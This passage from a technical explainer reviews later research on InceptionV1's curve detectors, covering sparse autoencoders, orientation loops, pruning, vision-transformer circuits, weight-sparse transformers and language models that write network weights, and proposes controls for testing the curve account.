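An improved copy would be evidence about InceptionV1 only if the improvements came from InceptionV1. Using standard techniques to make the copy less sensitive to colour would teach an engineer nothing about the trained network. To find how much each group of weights contributes, the engineer could add the colour-contrast neurons with their original connections, then the texture neurons, and measure the recovered share after each addition.

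Nanda's problems also include applying causal scrubbing to the curve algorithm, which would test whether the algorithm fully explains the curve detectors' behaviour inside InceptionV1 itself. In causal scrubbing, an experimenter replaces the activations that an account treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the account is complete, the behaviour should persist. Testing the curve detectors this way would require swapping activations between photographs that have the same curve in the same place but differ in everything else. Such pairs are much harder to find than pairs of sentences that differ by a single word.

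## What later studies say about the account

The 2021 account assumes that ten neurons carry out curve detection in 3b. Later studies have addressed that assumption more than the algorithm in the weights.

### More detectors than ten neurons

Gorton looked for curve detectors that don't coincide with single neurons. The search rests on superposition, the possibility Olah raised in his 2023 talk that a network spreads its features over combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these combinations. It approximates the list of activations x at one position in the image as

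x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction in the layer, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so most of the f's are zero at any given position.

Gorton trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's five early layers. The autoencoder for layer 3b had eight times as many features as neurons and covered only the branch that contains the curve detectors. Gorton tested its features on the same kind of drawn curves the original researchers used. Some features closely matched the known detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps between them. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and shows only some of the new detectors, so the total number of curve detectors is unknown.

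One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder also split this neuron into a separate detector for each orientation, plus a feature that still responded to both. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with a heavier penalty on active features, the feature that responded to both weakened and the two separate detectors grew stronger, so the combined feature is probably a fault of the autoencoder.

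These results correct the list of detectors and do not change the account of how each one is wired, but they complicate any edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector in one of the gaps has a direction made of 0.6 of neuron A and 0.8 of neuron B. A curve that excites it with a strength of 10 gives the neurons activations of 6 and 8. If an experimenter mistakes A for the whole detector and removes it, B stays at 8, and the strength along the feature's direction is still 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The prediction that removing A would eliminate the response is therefore wrong, even if the account of A's inputs is correct.

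Putting a hand-written copy of the ten neurons into InceptionV1 has a similar problem. The natural neurons may also carry part of the features in the gaps, and the copy would leave that part out. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from an incomplete list of detectors rather than from mistakes in the algorithm.

Another of Gorton's results may bear on the unexplained small weights. Olah and colleagues could not classify one neuron in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and Gabor-like patterns, some of which are the kind of feature that curve detectors are built from. A feature spread over many neurons would reach a curve detector through many small weights. If it has a component of 0.2 on each of 25 neurons, and each neuron has a weight of 0.05 to the detector, the total contribution is 25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. That is nearly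 as much as the single weight of 0.3 in the combing example. Gorton did not trace the features' connections, so this explanation of the small weights remains a guess.

Gorton also did not change any of the features to measure the effect on later layers. This matters because an autoencoder can find exactly the right direction for a feature and still fail to respond when the feature is present, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows in a toy model. Gorton's curve features do respond to curves, so they avoid that failure, but it is still unclear how much the rest of InceptionV1 uses them.

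### One loop of orientations

The new detectors may themselves be parts of something continuous. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied InceptionV1 with a method that gives each feature a block of several directions instead of one. A single block of 16 directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

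The researchers broke this loop down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first wave differs between curves facing opposite ways, while the second is the same for both.

A neuron can get a narrow response by adding such waves. As an illustration with equal weights, let θ be the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, and let the pre-activation be

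cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

This gives 3 for the preferred curve, 0.8 for a curve 36 degrees away, 0 at 45 degrees, and −1 at both 90 and 180 degrees. After ReLU, mostly a single bump around the preferred orientation remains. Shifting θ gives a detector for any other orientation, so the number of detectors doesn't have to be ten.

This supports the description of the detectors as rotated copies and makes the gaps between them less puzzling. It doesn't test the tangent algorithm, because Fel and colleagues measured responses to drawn curves and did not examine how the earlier layers produce the loop. They also didn't edit InceptionV1's weights. One way to edit them would be to use the projection that blinded the CoinRun agent. If an experimenter removed all the directions in the block, the later layers should lose information about curves at every orientation but keep information about straight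 lines.

### A copy of InceptionV1 that behaves differently

Anyone who repeats these experiments also has to check which version of InceptionV1 they are using. The original researchers used TensorFlow, while Lucent, a feature visualization library, includes a version for PyTorch, another machine learning framework. Gorton compared the two and found small differences in local response normalization, a step that scales a neuron's activation according to the activity of other neurons at the same position. Gorton found that these differences significantly change the model's behaviour, and submitted a correction to Lucent.

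The normalization has no trained weights, so the weight diagrams would look the same in both versions. But the activations would differ, and the curve detectors are sensitive to tiny changes in their input. Someone who edited the uncorrected version and got an unexpected result could easily blame the account of the circuit. It would be sensible to reproduce the published responses of 3b:379 to drawn curves before changing any weights.

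### How many connections a neuron needs

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested how much of a network can go before a chosen neuron's behaviour changes. They worked with kernels, the grids of weights between one neuron and another. Their method gives each kernel the score

average of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a is the signal passing through the kernel at some position, and ∂f/∂a is how much the chosen neuron's activation f changes with that signal. They kept the kernels with the highest scores, set the rest to zero and did no retraining. They then compared the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after.

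They applied this to 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several image classifiers, including Inception. This edits the weights of a trained network, but the paper has no results for the curve detectors. The most detailed results come from AlexNet, an older classifier. In a version of AlexNet with extra training to reduce the number of active kernels, they could remove half the kernels leading to any of 896 neurons and keep a correlation above 0.99 with the original responses. When they removed more, some neurons' responses deteriorated quickly, while others were preserved with 0.1% of the kernels. For one AlexNet neuron, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to reproduce its responses closely.

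This result is encouraging for the curve account, which also explains a neuron through a small share of its connections. But the Circuits researchers generally looked at the largest weights, and choosing kernels by weight size worked worse than choosing them by the score. The difference probably matters most in the early layers, where a large weight may contribute to some other neuron. The weights directly into a curve detector contribute only to that detector, so their size should be a better guide.

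The closest result to curve detection comes from an AlexNet neuron that responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles, then pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to just one arc. The pruned network still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but not to arcs at other angles. The circuits for two different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels. This fits the idea that networks build circles from separate detectors for differently oriented curves, though the study used a different network and a more complex shape.

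Applied to 3b:379, the method could measure how well the connections that the account explains reproduce the neuron's responses to photographs on their own.

### Curve detectors in vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues reported finding curve detectors in a vision transformer. This suggests that curve detectors are not a quirk of InceptionV1's design, because a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them instead of sliding the same small window across the picture. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features and found some in the second layer that each responded to curves at a particular angle. Together, these features covered the full 360 degrees.

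That part of the study tested only responses, but the researchers also traced one circuit, which leads to a detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast detectors feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curve and line detectors together feed the final one. The order is much the same as in InceptionV1, where the last step also uses both lines and simpler curves. This is decent evidence that the sequence is a common way to detect curves.

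The study by Kim and colleagues is weaker evidence for the wiring. They used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing a feature without actually changing it. They also averaged each feature over all image patches, which discards its position. The tangent rule is a claim about position, so their circuit can't confirm or refute it.

They tested whether their circuits reproduce the transformer's behaviour and report a score of 94% in one model. But those circuits lead to object categories such as "Granny Smith", and the paper reports no such score for the curve circuit.

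### Testing whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, where the original curve work was done, sets a more demanding standard. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

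For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. The researchers also removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact to test whether it is necessary, and performance fell severely. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections.

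No one has run either test on the curve account inside InceptionV1, since the hand-written version is a separate network. If an experimenter froze everything in InceptionV1 that the account doesn't mention, the detectors would probably still respond to drawn curves. Their response to photographs is harder to predict, because the frozen connections could include whatever the hand-written network lacks for handling colour and texture.

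In the necessity test, arithmetic alone would cause some drop in the response to curves, so the important result is the size of the drop.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One of their models counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both kinds of input caused the complete model to make mistakes. This is close to what Olah and colleagues wanted from edits, except that it changes the input instead of the weights.

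The curve account could make similar predictions. For example, if an arc is drawn as a row of short, separate strokes, the detector should fire when each stroke lies along the arc's tangent. If each stroke is turned by 90 degrees in place, the response should largely disappear, apart from what combing contributes.

It would be unfair to expect InceptionV1's circuits to be as tidy as those in Gao and colleagues' models, which were trained to have tidy circuits and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Even these tests don't satisfy Gao and colleagues, who think full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing. The curve account has not been tested that way either.

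### Weights written by language models

Few people could write weights by hand in 2021. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, can write small working networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated its experiment with the video game Breakout. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report.

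Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, whereas a network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights. Two language models independently translated one of Astra's Breakout networks back into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested.

Without showing it any examples, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network used detectors for strokes, bars and loops, and was right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) found a similar gap between written and trained networks. Unlike the trained networks, the written ones contained textbook filters and a few rounded values.

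So a network can work, at least roughly, without resembling a trained one inside. This strengthens the objection that Olah's copy might show only that its algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It also suggests a control that was impractical in 2021, which is to ask a language model to write curve detectors from general knowledge and compare them with InceptionV1's. If they matched the natural neurons as well as Olah's copy does, the copy's match would be little evidence that Olah had understood InceptionV1. However, the language model was probably trained on the Circuits articles, which would weaken the control.

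Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit a trained language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Changing 0.016% of its weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. But *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit can improve a score because someone searched until they found one that worked. Olah and colleagues' criterion avoids this problem because it requires the prediction to be made before the edit.

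A public benchmark called wspbench now scores such predictions. But according to *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026), the benchmark's edits also change simple statistics of the weights, so a model could detect an edit without understanding the network.

Another useful safeguard is to compare an edit with a random one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies this test to methods that split a network's weights into components. The researchers removed the components linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the effects were confined to that feature. In the language model Qwen-3-8B, their own method did 6.7 times as well as random removal, while Goodfire's method, VPD, did only 0.9 times as well.

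None of these 2026 studies edits the curve detectors. The equivalent control for an edit that removes combing would be to remove the same number of other weights of similar size. If that reduced combing just as much, the experimenter would have no reason to believe the explanation of the perpendicular-line weights.
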